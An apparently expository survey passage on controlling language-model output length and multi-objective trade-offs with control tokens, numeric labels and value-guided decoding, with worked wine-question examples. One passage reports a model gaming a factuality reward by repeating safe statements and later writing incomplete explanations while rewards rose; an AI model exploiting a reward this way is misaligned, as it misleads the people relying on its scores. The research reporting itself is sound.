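To meet a length target, a model also has to keep track of how much it has written. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, asked Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to summarise government reports in a given number of tokens, between 100 and 400. They then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked how long it was. The estimates were accurate for short texts but got worse as the texts grew, and the gap between requested and actual length also widened.

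In a larger test on the same reports, the targets ran from 100 to 400 in steps of 50, in either tokens or words. Llama-3.1-8B missed by an average of 109 when the target was in tokens and 33 when it was in words. Both sets of prompts contained the same numbers, so misreading the target can't explain the difference. Llama also estimated the length of its summaries better in words than in tokens, which suggests that the problem is counting.

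Xiao and colleagues then had a program interrupt the model at the end of each sentence and insert the length so far, such as "used_tokens=112". Without further training, this reduced Qwen3-8B's average error from 52 tokens to 23, and Llama's from 109 to 34. The method can only work if the model relates the running total to the target, and both are numbers written as text. The smaller Qwen3-4B's error rose from 58 tokens to 61, and fell to 26 only when the prompt also included a worked example.

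Fine-tuning also helped. Xiao and colleagues collected the models' answers to 10,240 general questions and replaced the target length in each prompt with the answer's actual length, give or take ten tokens. RiC makes the same kind of correction when it relabels self-generated responses. Training on the corrected prompts reduced Qwen3-8B's error on test questions from 60 tokens to 24, and training with the running count reduced it to 16. Most of the original error therefore disappeared once the model had learned how the numbers in the prompt related to its output.

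When the researchers used the counter without fine-tuning on these questions, Qwen3-8B came within ten tokens of the target more often, but its average error didn't fall, and a judge model's quality score dropped from 7.83 to 6.78. After fine-tuning with the counter, the score was 8.01.

Models represent some kind of token count internally. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict, from a model's hidden states (the vectors that pass between its layers), how many tokens of a one-sentence summary the model had written so far. The network's predictions accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the count when it used the output of the attention mechanism in Llama-2-7B's second layer, which combines information from earlier tokens.

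They then multiplied a few of the values that most strongly encode the count. Positive multipliers tended to shorten the summaries and negative ones lengthened them, with no loss of information according to human raters. The shortening worked best when the prompt stated the lengths of both the source and the summary. These results are consistent with those of Xiao and colleagues, because a count that is easy to extract in a one-sentence summary may still be hard for a model to use over hundreds of tokens.

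Moon and colleagues also cite Heinzerling and Inui, who found directions in a model's hidden states that encode numeric properties. Shifting the hidden states along such a direction changes the model's predictions. If fine-tuning on RiC's labels uses such directions, the model would treat "0.8" and "1.2" as points on a scale rather than as unrelated strings. But none of these studies examined reward labels.

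Much larger models also miss length targets. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, adapted a benchmark so that every target is between 32 and 1,024 tokens. When a prompt asked for an exact length, Claude Opus 4.6 missed by 66 per cent of the target on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 91 per cent and GPT-5.4 by 135 per cent. The test is harsh because each model has to count in tokens, as defined by its own tokenizer.

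The same three leading models scored between 98.9 and 100 out of 100 when the target was a minimum length, but only 51.5 to 70.7 when it was a maximum. This pattern suggests that they generally write too much, since confusing one number with another should produce errors in both directions. The low scores therefore don't prove that the models can't read numbers, but the high scores aren't good evidence that they read them accurately, because a long enough answer satisfies any minimum.

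### Numbers that bypass the text

Even if models did misread numbers, control tokens would be only one remedy. A developer can also feed the reward weights or targets into the model's computation without writing them as text. This avoids the tokenizer and allows intermediate values that a finite list of tokens leaves out.

*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) turns preference weights into eight vectors, of the same kind as token embeddings, and places them in front of the prompt. Two small networks convert the weights into two matrices, whose product is the same size as a starting block of eight vectors. Multiplying this product and the block entry by entry gives the vectors that the model receives. If Ada's weight on humour moves from 0.80 to 0.81, these vectors can all shift slightly. Training draws new random weights at each step and minimises the weighted sum of the DPO losses,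 one for each objective.

This model was compared with eleven separately trained models and a version of Rewarded Soups on a safety dataset with two objectives. The comparison used hypervolume, the area between the Pareto front and a fixed reference point, where higher is better. On Alpaca-7B, the conditioned model scored 0.1689, the separate models 0.1687 and Rewarded Soups 0.1427. Training took 8,520 seconds for the conditioned model, 94,156 for the separate models and 17,139 for Rewarded Soups. On the much smaller GPT-2, the conditioned model had a clearer lead over both.

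The fronts in that comparison plot losses on existing pairs of responses. They show that the weights change which response the model favours, but not how much the weights change what it writes. Ren and colleagues also didn't test the same weights written as text. They avoided text because a vector of real numbers doesn't fit into tokenized input, and they thought attaching one directly might stop the model from producing meaningful responses. RiC and MO-ODPO avoid this difficulty by writing the numbers as digits.

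COS-DPO also has a control that never enters the model at all. Let s₀ be the score that the original model gives a response, and s the score from the fine-tuned model. The combination

(1 − 1/c) s₀ + (1/c) s

stays closer to the original model when c is larger than 1 and moves further from it when c is smaller. Ren and colleagues prove that this combination is an optimal solution for training with the DPO constant β multiplied by c, so changing the strength requires no new training. It does require scores from both models. They demonstrated it on ranking search results, not on generated text.

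Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *MAVIS*, leave the language model unchanged and apply the weights as it writes. For each objective, they train a small value model, which looks at an unfinished response and estimates the reward that the finished one will get. At each step, the language model proposes its most probable next tokens, and a program adjusts their probabilities:

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) exp(β Σ λ_m V_m(s, a)).

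Here s is the text so far, a is a possible next token, π₀ is the original model's probability, λ_m is the weight on objective m, V_m is that objective's estimated value if the model chooses a, and β sets the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose the answer to the wine question could begin with "Pour" or "Blot". The original model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, so it would choose "Pour" 25 per cent of the time if these were the only options. The value models estimate humour and helpfulness at 1.2 and −0.8 after "Pour", and at −0.5 and 1.0 after "Blot". With β = 2, Ada's weights (0.8 on humour, 0.2 on helpfulness) raise the chance of "Pour" to 71 per cent, and Ben's reduce it to 4 per cent. If Ada changes her weight on humour to 0.81, the chance rises to 73 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.)

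Carleton and colleagues tested MAVIS on dialogue and summarization with Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its Pareto fronts lay outside those of Rewarded Soups. On the 7-billion-parameter model, MAVIS's fronts also matched or exceeded those of reinforcement learning run separately for each set of objective weights. Each point on the fronts came from only 100 test prompts, with three responses per prompt.

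Carleton and colleagues also trained a version of MO-ODPO, which puts the objective weights in the prompt. It sometimes matched or exceeded the MAVIS front, but they found it had "far worse steerability" and concluded that prompt conditioning is poorly suited to diverse preferences. This result is a reason for caution about expressing weights as text, but it doesn't show that the model misread the numbers. Gupta and colleagues found that a poor choice of training weights can also make MO-ODPO ignore its prompt, which may have happened here.

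With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, MAVIS won 62 per cent of a judge model's comparisons against MO-ODPO on the 13-billion-parameter model but only 35.5 per cent on the 7-billion-parameter model.

Adding an objective to MAVIS requires training only one new value model, whereas a model conditioned on objective weights needs retraining. But each value model took one to four rounds of generating responses and training on them, which, according to the paper, can take longer than fine-tuning one language model per objective. The value models also have to run while the language model writes, scoring several candidate tokens at each step.

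Zhang and colleagues measured this second drawback for LenVM, which applies the same idea to length. Its value model estimates how much text remains. When the target is an exact length, the program picks the candidate token whose estimate best fits the number of tokens left. On Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the average error from 71 to 44 per cent of the target length. Running the value model at every step made generation 4.55 times slower. Skipping it wherever the language model was already fairly certain of the next token reduced the slowdown to 1.9 times.

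LenVM also improved a slower method that revises each answer over eight rounds, reducing its average error from 14 to 6 per cent. All of these comparisons use the same language model, which means that much of the original error came from how the model generated text rather than from a limit on what it could generate.

MAVIS works with weights. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, who are not the group behind LenVM, built a comparable method for target scores, called Pre-Control. A small network predicts the finished response's scores from the language model's last hidden state, h. At each step, the method edits that state to bring the predictions closer to the targets:

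h ← h − α ∇_h Σ w_i (V_i(h) − τ_i)².

V_i(h) is the predicted score for attribute i, τ_i is its target, w_i is the importance of hitting that target, and α is the size of the edit. The gradient ∇_h points in the direction that would increase the total error fastest, so the method moves h the opposite way.

Unlike RiC, Pre-Control has a rule for targets that no response can reach, which is to minimise the squared error. For the impossible wine request (humour 1.6, helpfulness 1.4), with equal importance on both, the rule selects the answer with jokes throughout, a sensible compromise. Its squared error is 1.81, compared with 3.05 for the next best, the answer with a single pun. In practice, Pre-Control follows predictions from an unfinished response and may not find the best answer.

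Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested Pre-Control on Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, with targets from 0 to 4 on five attributes. For general dialogue, these were helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They counted a success only when a response that had missed its targets before editing matched all of them afterwards. By this measure, they report significantly higher success rates than the baselines, which included prompts that explained the scale and stated the desired scores. The prompted models had not been trained on such labels, however, so the comparison doesn't show that editing beats a numeric label learned through fine-tuning.

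If methods like these continue to work, poor number reading won't be enough reason to replace continuous values with a short list of tokens. Tokens would still be simpler to use. Pre-Control needs access to hidden states and computes a gradient for every token it generates, and MAVIS needs the model's token probabilities and a value model for each objective. After fine-tuning, a label in the prompt requires none of these. Zhang, Ye and colleagues also use Pre-Control to generate training data, so that a second model can learn the behaviour and run without edits to its hidden states. But if that second model has to serve both Ada and Ben, it will again need a signal that identifies which of them is asking.

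## Turning reward scores into discrete labels

A control token doesn't state a numeric score, so a program must assign responses to tokens before training begins. Researchers have done this by ranking responses and giving each slice of the ranking a token, by grading each objective on a short scale, or by matching each response to a whole preference profile.

The table shows these rules applied to the five answers to the wine question, assuming the answers come from a large dataset in which humour and helpfulness are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation one.

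| Response | Humour, helpfulness | Fifth, by even sum | Fifth, per objective | Grade, per objective | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-dye joke | 1.6, −1.2 | 4 | 5, 1 | 8, 2 | Ada (90) |
| Jokes throughout | 0.6, 0.5 | 4 | 4, 4 | 6, 6 | Even (78) |
| One pun at the end | 0.0, 0.7 | 4 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | Ben (75) |
| Plain instructions | −0.8, 1.4 | 4 | 2, 5 | 3, 7 | Ben (88) |
| Vague apology | −0.9, −0.4 | 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | Ben (27) |

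Fifths are numbered from 1 (lowest) to 5. Grades run from 0 to 9 and rise by one for every half point of score, with grade 5 starting at 0.0. The profiles are Ada's weights, Ben's weights and even weights. Each answer gets the profile whose weighted sum ranks it highest against the rest of the dataset. The figure in brackets is the percentage of the dataset that the answer outscores under that profile.

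### Quantile tokens for one reward

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, trained GPT-2 to drop unwanted habits such as toxic or repetitive text. Their method uses a single reward and repeats three steps:

1. Give the model every training prompt along with the token for the highest reward. Score its responses and add them to a pool, which starts out with responses from the original model.
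2. Sort the whole pool by reward and cut it into K equal parts, or quantiles, each with its own token, r_1 to r_K.
3. Fine-tune the model on examples drawn evenly from all the quantiles, with the matching token in each prompt.

The third step maximises the average of

log p(y | x, r_k) − β Σ_t KL( p₀(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p(· | x, y_<t, r_k) ).

The first term is ordinary conditional fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original model, p₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

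If the reward is the equally weighted sum of humour and helpfulness, four of the five wine answers fall in the same fifth and get the same token. That token separates them from the vague apology, but Ada can't use it to ask for jokes, and Ben can't use it to ask for plain instructions.

Cutting the pool into equal parts gives every token the same number of examples, whereas RiC's more extreme numeric labels have almost no examples. But the tokens don't show how far apart the scores are. All humour scores above 0.84 are in the top fifth and get the same token. The plain instructions and the apology differ by only 0.1 on humour, but get different tokens because a cut falls between them.

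What a quantile token means also depends on the pool, which Lu and colleagues sort again in every round. If new responses raised the pool's average humour by one point, the answer with jokes throughout would drop from the fourth quintile to the second, even though its text had not changed. In their experiments, toxicity fell from round to round under every token, so the level each token stood for changed. Within any round, toxicity still fell steadily from the token for the worst quantile to the token for the best.

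With five quantiles, the trained model wrote at least one toxic response in 25 attempts for 3.5 per cent of test prompts, compared with 52.0 per cent for the original GPT-2 large and 4.4 per cent for GPT-2 large trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Lu and colleagues then varied the loop. In the table below, toxicity is the highest score among 25 responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, and is usually lower for more fluent text.

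| Source of new responses | Quantiles used in training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, best token | All | 0.194 | 12.72 |
| Current model, random token | All | 0.286 | 12.40 |
| Original model | All | 0.291 | 12.53 |
| Current model, best token | Best only | 0.115 | 21.92 |

Exploring with random tokens was hardly better than going back to the original model. Lu and colleagues explain that random tokens spread the search evenly and so find fewer responses that improve the pool. Training on only the best quantile gave the lowest toxicity, but the text became less fluent and much less varied, probably because the model overfitted to a small set of examples.

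Ada and Ben have different best tokens, so a developer who wants to serve both can't simply explore with the best one. RiC avoided this problem by requesting the maximum on every objective except one.

Lu and colleagues tried up to nine quantiles, and using more of them reduced toxicity further but made the text slightly less fluent. A narrower top quantile has a higher average reward. If scores are normally distributed, the top fifth averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, and the top ninth averages 1.70. They requested only the best quantile in this test, so it doesn't show how the number of quantiles affects accuracy at the middle levels.

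Because each separate token has its own entry in the embedding table, a developer can erase the tokens for toxic quantiles before releasing the model. Lu and colleagues expect this to make toxic text less likely, though not impossible. A developer couldn't erase the digits used in numeric labels, because the model needs them for other text.

### One quantile token per reward

Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues extended Quark to several rewards in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023). They trained T5-large (0.7 billion parameters) to write a short explanation and then answer a question. Three automatically scored rewards measured whether the explanation was plausible, free of repetition and consistent with the correct answer. A fourth reward recorded whether the model's answer was correct.

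In one version of the method, every training example has a token for each reward from the start. In another, training begins with the tokens for one reward and adds the others in stages. Ramnath and colleagues compared both with a baseline that applies Quark to the product of the rewards, so each example has only one token.

Both versions with separate tokens beat the single token on all five question-answering datasets, by 1.0 to 3.5 points on a combined score of the four measures. The single-token scores ranged from 59.75 to 76.71.

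However, the product may be a weak baseline because the consistency score can be negative. When it is, a more plausible explanation gets a lower product unless the program rescales the rewards first. A weighted sum would not have this problem. The comparison also doesn't test trade-offs, because the aim was to make every reward high at once. It shows that a small model can learn several reward tokens together, but not that it could follow a request for high humour and low helpfulness.

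For the wine question, separate tokens recover most of the information that the single token lost. The tie-dye joke is now in the top fifth for humour and the bottom fifth for helpfulness, while the plain instructions are in the second fifth for humour and the top fifth for helpfulness. Ten tokens, five for each score, describe 25 combinations. If the scores were independent, a dataset of 160,000 responses would have about 6,400 examples of each. If humour and helpfulness conflict, fewer responses will be in the top fifth for both, which is the combination many users would want.

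Sorting reward scores into labels can't correct a bad score. When Ramnath and colleagues tried to reward factual accuracy by prompting a larger model to check whether each explanation was correct, T5-large learned to repeat safe statements, such as that the snow leopard is a cat. After they added a reward for varied wording, it began to write incomplete explanations instead. Rewards rose in both cases even though the explanations got worse.

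### Levels written as digits

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, graded seven attributes from 0 to 9. They started with human ratings between 0 and 1 from the Open Assistant dataset and converted them to whole numbers. A label looks like this:

quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0

Training has four steps. A first model learns to write the label for a given prompt and response. It then labels other datasets, and a second model learns to produce responses from prompts with labels. Finally, the second model generates new responses, the first model labels them with their actual attributes, and the second trains on the result. For this last step, Dong and colleagues requested only combinations of attribute values that occurred in the data with a quality of 9. Seven attributes with ten levels each allow ten million combinations, many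 of which may be impossible to satisfy in a single response.

The grades in the wine table have fixed widths, so a response's label doesn't depend on how good the other responses are. The plain instructions and the apology now share a humour grade of 3, and the answer with jokes throughout and the one with a single pun share a helpfulness grade of 6. Unlike quantiles, fixed grades leave few examples at the extremes, and about 2 per cent of the invented dataset would have a humour grade of 9.

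Dong and colleagues tested toxicity control in a 43-billion-parameter model, using 100 prompts that had drawn harmful replies from other models. When they requested toxicity levels of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the average scores on a toxicity classifier were 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. The scores rose with the requested level, but more than half of the increase came between levels 0 and 3. They also spanned only 0.041 on the classifier's scale of 0 to 1.

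The humour test used only two prompts. Asked for a joke, the model produced one at level 9 but answered that it didn't know any at level 6 or below. Asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at levels up to 3, added a playful remark to the list at level 6, and answered "By spending it with you, of course!" at level 9. Level 6 therefore produced a little humour on one prompt and none on the other.

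Later work kept the method but changed the scale and the training. *HelpSteer* (2023) used levels from 0 to 4 with Llama 2 models. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM does not explicitly enforce the requested levels, as it only learns from labelled examples. Its revised version, SteerLM 2.0, uses a model that predicts P(a | x, y), the probability that response y to prompt x has attributes a. By Bayes' rule, the ideal distribution of responses to a request is

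P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) P(y | x).

SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses to each request and trains the language model to bring its probabilities closer to this ideal.

Conditional fine-tuning can also degrade the generated text. The version of SteerLM in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) moved far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity. Its training responses were gathered and labelled differently from those of Dong and colleagues, so the result may not apply to their version.

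In *Controllable Preference Optimization*, published in 2024, the levels run from 1 to 5 and cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, write each label in angle brackets, for example "Helpfulness:5", and a prompt may set a level for some objectives and leave the rest open. After conditional fine-tuning of Mistral-7B, they continue with DPO on pairs of responses and prefer the one with the higher value of

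R = Σ ω_i g_i,

where g_i = −λ_i |p_i − c_i| if the prompt sets a level for objective i, and g_i = p_i if it doesn't. Here p_i is the response's score, c_i the requested level, ω_i the weight of the objective and λ_i the strength of control.

Suppose the answer with jokes throughout scores 4 on both humour and helpfulness, while the plain instructions score 1 on humour and 5 on helpfulness. The objectives have equal weights and λ is 1. If the prompt contains only "Humour:5", the jokes get 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 4 = 1.5 and the plain instructions get 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 5 = 0.5. If it contains "Humour:1", the values are 0.5 and 2.5, so the plain instructions win. A response that overshoots the requested level loses as much as one that falls equally short, so this stage trains the model to match the requested level, not just to score higher when a higher level is requested.

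GPT-4 scored the finished model's responses from 1 to 10 on a separate benchmark for each objective:

| Label in the prompt | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness:5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 |
| Honesty:5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 |
| Harmlessness:5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 |
| None (ordinary DPO model) | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 |

Each label gave the best result on its own objective, so changing the label changed the behaviour, but the side effects were large. When a prompt specifies only "Harmlessness:5", the formula favours as much helpfulness as possible, yet the model was less helpful than the one trained with ordinary DPO. Raising λ strengthened control, while response quality improved at first and then declined. Guo and colleagues chose λ = 0.4.

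The reported overall average is 7.69 when each benchmark gets its matching label, well above the 6.38 for ordinary DPO. With the same label on every benchmark, the average is 6.26, 6.71 or 5.92, depending on the label, so most of the advantage depends on knowing which objective the next prompt will test. Combining labels may help. When a user asked how to hide money from the police, the model listed methods under "Helpfulness:5" and "Honesty:5", but with "Harmlessness:5" added it called this illegal and suggested lawful ways to protect savings.

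Dong and colleagues developed SteerLM at NVIDIA, whose documentation calls the levels "categorical labels". Guo and colleagues call theirs preference tokens. Both methods write each level as a digit, so the labels share features of control tokens and numbers. As with control tokens, there are few levels and no decimal points to misread. But the model has seen digits before and may already treat 7 as lying between 6 and 8, which it could not do with ten newly added tokens. Good control with these labels is therefore evidence that a short list of levels can work, but not that the model can do without digits. The format is still in use, and *Steerable by Design* (2026) trains a baseline on SteerLM-style labels.

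### One token for a whole profile

UC-MOA replaces the separate levels with a single label for the whole trade-off. Cheng and colleagues begin by building a library of utility functions. Each is a small neural network that takes a reward vector z, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns one number. They keep the network's weights at zero or above, so a higher reward can never lower the result. To make sure that it always raises the result, they add a small term:

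ĝ_i(z) = g_i(z) + (ε / K) Σ z_k,

where K is the number of objectives and ε is 0.01.

The library is useful only if its functions differ. For each function, training measures the distance to the most similar other function in the library:

L_val = min_{j≠i} E[(g_i(z) − g_j(z))²],

averaged over reward vectors drawn evenly from the whole range. A second measure, L_grad, does the same for slopes, which it estimates from the change in each function between two random points. The full objective is μ L_val + (1 − μ) L_grad, with μ between 0 and 1. Cheng and colleagues call this a diversity loss, but training has to increase it, because a larger value means more distinct functions.

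L_val treats functions that differ only in scale, such as z₁ and 0.5 z₁, as distinct, even though they rank all responses in the same order and so represent the same preference. In principle, a library could therefore increase its measured diversity just by rescaling its functions.

Cheng and colleagues also tried UC-MOA with linear functions, which work like preference weights. This gave reasonable trade-offs, but the learned functions, which can be nonlinear, did better.

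To label a response, a program computes its utility under every function and ranks each result against the utilities that the same function gives to a reference dataset:

percentile_j(z) = rank of ĝ_j(z) in the reference dataset / size of the dataset.

The program labels each response with the index of the function that gives it the highest percentile. It writes the question, then the marker `<max_utility_index>`, then this index, and conditional fine-tuning proceeds as usual. In later rounds, the model writes new responses. The program labels them by their percentiles among other recent responses and keeps the better ones for further training.

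The last column of the wine table follows this rule with three linear functions. The plain instructions, the answer with one pun and the vague apology all get Ben's token. The apology scores higher than only 27 per cent of the dataset under Ben's weights, but it does even worse under the other two sets of weights. The rule labels each response with the profile it suits best, however bad the response is, so a model that learned UC-MOA's labels perfectly would sometimes give Ben a vague apology. MO-ODPO instead starts with a profile and picks the better of two responses for it.

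A filter can prevent this. Cheng and colleagues list a percentile threshold of 0.7, which would remove the apology and keep the other four answers. They probably apply it only to model-generated responses, because their worked example labels a response whose highest percentile, 67.67, is below the threshold.

The percentile rule can also leave balanced profiles with few examples. In the invented dataset, about 9 per cent of responses would get the even token, and about 46 per cent each would get Ada's and Ben's tokens. A response gets the even token only if it scores above average on both objectives by similar amounts, while poor responses all get Ada's or Ben's token.

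The profile token discards more information than any other label in the table. It records only which trade-off a response fits, not how funny or helpful the response is. But its length doesn't depend on the number of objectives.

### Choosing a token for a user

A user of UC-MOA doesn't need to know what the indices mean. One way to choose an index starts from the user's weights. A program converts them into a target reward vector, for example with a linear rule, and selects

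i* = the j that maximises g_j(z_target).

A linear rule did worse than the alternatives in RiC, but it may do less harm in UC-MOA, which uses the target only to pick an index and does not pass it to the model.

A bigger problem is that the selection compares raw utilities, while the training labels came from percentiles, and the two can give different results. Suppose the library contains only two functions, A = z₁ and B = 0.5 z₂, where z₁ is humour and z₂ is helpfulness. The two rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Ben's target is 0.5 for humour and 0.9 for helpfulness.

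| | Function A (z₁) | Function B (0.5 z₂) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw utility, for users | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |
| Percentile, for training labels | 50 | 90 | B |

A training response with exactly the rewards Ben wants would carry token B, but Ben gets token A. In this dataset, responses with token A average 0.67 for humour and 0.33 for helpfulness, and those with token B average the reverse. Ben would therefore get mostly jokes after asking mainly for help. The small ε term doesn't change the result because it adds 0.007 to both utilities.

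The rules disagree whenever z₂ is larger than z₁ but less than twice as large, which holds for a quarter of all possible targets. A library with more functions could do better or worse, depending on how much their scales differ. A function with high values everywhere would be selected for nearly every user.

Cheng and colleagues knew that scales can differ. They justify percentiles partly because stretching a function doesn't change them, and they normalised each function's values before comparing them in their consistency test. That test can't reveal the mismatch, because it starts from an index that has already been chosen and so skips the step that picks one for a user.

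Users can also rate a few example responses. The program picks the function whose raw values have the lowest average squared error against those ratings. This suits people who can't express their preferences as weights, but it is sensitive to scale too. Suppose Ada cares only about humour and tends to give low ratings. She gives 0.30 to a response with a humour score of 0.8 and a helpfulness score of 0.4, and 0.15 to one with these scores reversed. Function A predicts 0.8 and 0.4, for an average squared error of 0.156. Function B predicts 0.2 and 0.4, for an error of 0.036. The program picks B, the helpfulness function, although Ada rated the funnier response higher.

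The revised version of the UC-MOA paper still contains both selection rules. The mismatch is easy to fix, so the experiments may have used a corrected rule in the code. Ranking the target's utilities against the reference dataset would give Ben token B, and comparing the order of Ada's ratings with the order under each function would give her token A.

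## Whether the model ties the token to the profile

Choosing the right token for Ben helps only if the model has learned which profile that token stands for. This link between a token and its profile is the binding. It exists when changing only the token in the prompt changes the responses as intended. Without it, the token may have no effect or an unintended one, such as making answers shorter.

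### How a token gets its meaning

Suppose the training data contain as many jokes as plain answers. Jokes make up 90 per cent of the responses with Ada's token and 10 per cent of those with Ben's. The two new embeddings start at the same point, so at first the model predicts a joke half of the time under either token. In a toy version of the network, the probability of a joke is

p = σ(u · e + b),

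where e is the token's embedding, u is the direction that makes jokes more likely, and b is the effect of everything else in the prompt. Each training example shifts the embedding by

Δe = η (j − p) u,

where j is 1 for a joke and 0 for a plain answer, and η is the step size.

Over Ada's examples, j − p initially averages 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so her embedding moves towards jokes. Ben's average is −0.4, so his moves the other way. The steps cancel out once the model predicts jokes 90 per cent of the time with Ada's token and 10 per cent of the time with Ben's. A real network adjusts its other parameters too, but a token still gets its meaning from how the responses paired with it differ from what the model would have predicted without it.

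The more the token improves prediction, the more training favours using it. The table gives this improvement in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

| Training data | Jokes with Ada's token | Jokes with Ben's token | Bits saved per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate labels | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| A fifth of the labels swapped | 74% | 26% | 0.17 |
| Similar profiles | 55% | 45% | 0.007 |

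Swapping a fifth of the labels removes about two thirds of the benefit. UC-MOA gives each response the token of the utility function that ranks it highest, so this kind of noise can arise whenever two functions nearly tie. In the worked example by Cheng and colleagues, a response about merging onto a highway ranks at the 67.67th percentile under utility 2 and the 56.65th under utility 7. If the gap were smaller, a slight error in one reward score could change the response's token.

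Similar profiles also take more examples to tell apart. With shares of 55 and 45 per cent, the difference reaches twice its standard error at about 200 responses per token. Ten equally common tokens in a dataset of 160,000 responses would have 16,000 each, which is more than enough. But Cheng and colleagues list only 1,000 samples for the later rounds of self-generated responses, or about 100 per token before filtering.

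The link between token and profile is also hard to learn because the model is trained to predict each word of a response from the prompt and all the earlier words. Once the answer to the wine question has begun "Pour on the rest of the bottle", those words already show that it is a joke, and Ada's token adds little information. The token therefore helps mostly with predicting the opening words. With some prompts, such as "Tell me a joke", it doesn't help at all, because the prompt already determines what kind of answer follows.

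### Tokens that mainly shortened the sentence

In the toy network, u stands for jokes because the answers differ only in whether they are jokes. If the jokes in a real dataset are also shorter than the plain answers, a model can predict them partly by predicting short answers, and Ada's token may come to mean "short".

Martin, Villemonte de la Clergerie and colleagues (2019), in *Controllable Sentence Simplification*, found this kind of error in ACCESS, a small model that rewrites sentences in simpler language. They trained it from scratch on 296,402 pairs of sentences from the English and Simple English Wikipedias, so it had no pretrained knowledge of what any label meant. The model has control tokens for four attributes:

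- length in characters
- similarity to the source sentence
- rarity of the words
- depth of the sentence's grammatical structure

Each token stands for a ratio or similarity score, rounded to steps of 0.05. A length token of 0.80, for example, means that the output sentence should have 80 per cent as many characters as the source. Each attribute has 40 possible values, and each value has its own entry in the vocabulary.

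To see what the tokens did, Martin and colleagues first trained a separate model for each attribute. The tokens for similarity, word rarity and grammatical depth mainly made the sentences shorter. Deleting words makes a sentence less like its source, often removes rare words, and leaves less room for nested grammar. Shortening accompanied changes in all three attributes in the training pairs, so each model could easily follow its token by shortening the sentence.

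They then trained each of these tokens together with the length token and kept length at 1.00 when generating text, which separated the tokens' effects. The length token already tells the model how long the target sentence is, so the word-rarity token can improve predictions only through differences between sentences of similar length. In one example, a sentence about trails, the word-rarity token now changed "designated as" to "called", while the depth token split the sentence in two.

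Martin and colleagues tested the tokens on 2,000 sentences with targets of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, and plotted every token against every attribute. The length token worked best. The lengths clustered around each target with little overlap, although shorter sentences also had simpler grammar and were less similar to the source. The similarity token clearly affected similarity. The other two tokens controlled their attributes less well, even with length held at 1.00. In the trails example, asking for a word-rarity ratio of 0.25 simplified the wording no further than asking for 0.75.

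Extreme targets could also damage the content. At a word-rarity target of 0.50, a sentence about Iron Maiden's debut album became a claim that Iron Maiden is a city in Arkansas. A similarity target of 0.25 produced ungrammatical and meaningless text.

The word-rarity token mainly shortened sentences when it was used without the length token, but a better benchmark score would not have revealed this faulty binding. SARI, a standard measure for text simplification, compares the words a model adds, keeps and deletes with those in human simplifications. The word-rarity token on its own raised SARI from 37.06 to 39.35, more than any other single token did.

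The same error could easily occur in alignment, because reward models tend to give long answers higher scores. If a developer sorts responses by such a model's helpfulness score, a token for "helpfulness, top fifth" could come to mean "long". Scoring the results with the same reward model would hide the problem, since the long answers would again get high scores. Adding a length token and holding it fixed, as Martin and colleagues did, would help to show whether the helpfulness token has any effect besides length.

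### UC-MOA's consistency test

UC-MOA directly tests whether the model ties each label to its utility function. On the task that trades harmlessness against humour, Cheng and colleagues added the label for utility 8 to every prompt and scored the responses under all ten utility functions, normalising each function's values separately. Utility 8 had the highest average, 0.68, while the averages for the other nine ranged from 0.49 to 0.58. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model reliably follows the requested objective.

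The paper reports this test for only one requested index and gives no scores for utility 8 under the other nine tokens. Without those scores, we can't tell whether the token raised utility 8 or whether utility 8 would have been high anyway. The table shows invented results for a model that ignores its tokens.

| Token in the prompt | Ada's utility | Even utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
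| Ada's | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Even | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Ben's | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

If a researcher tests only Ben's token, Ben's utility is highest and the model passes. The other two rows show that the token did not cause this result.

A column can be high simply because of the function's shape. If a reward z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, z² averages 0.33 and √z averages 0.67 on the same responses. Putting the two functions on a common scale doesn't remove this difference, because both already run from 0 to 1. UC-MOA's learned functions can be nonlinear, so their averages may differ in this way too.

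A model that has learned its tokens can also fail a test that compares utilities within a row. The next table shows invented results for such a model.

| Token in the prompt | Ada's utility | Even utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Even | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Ben's | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

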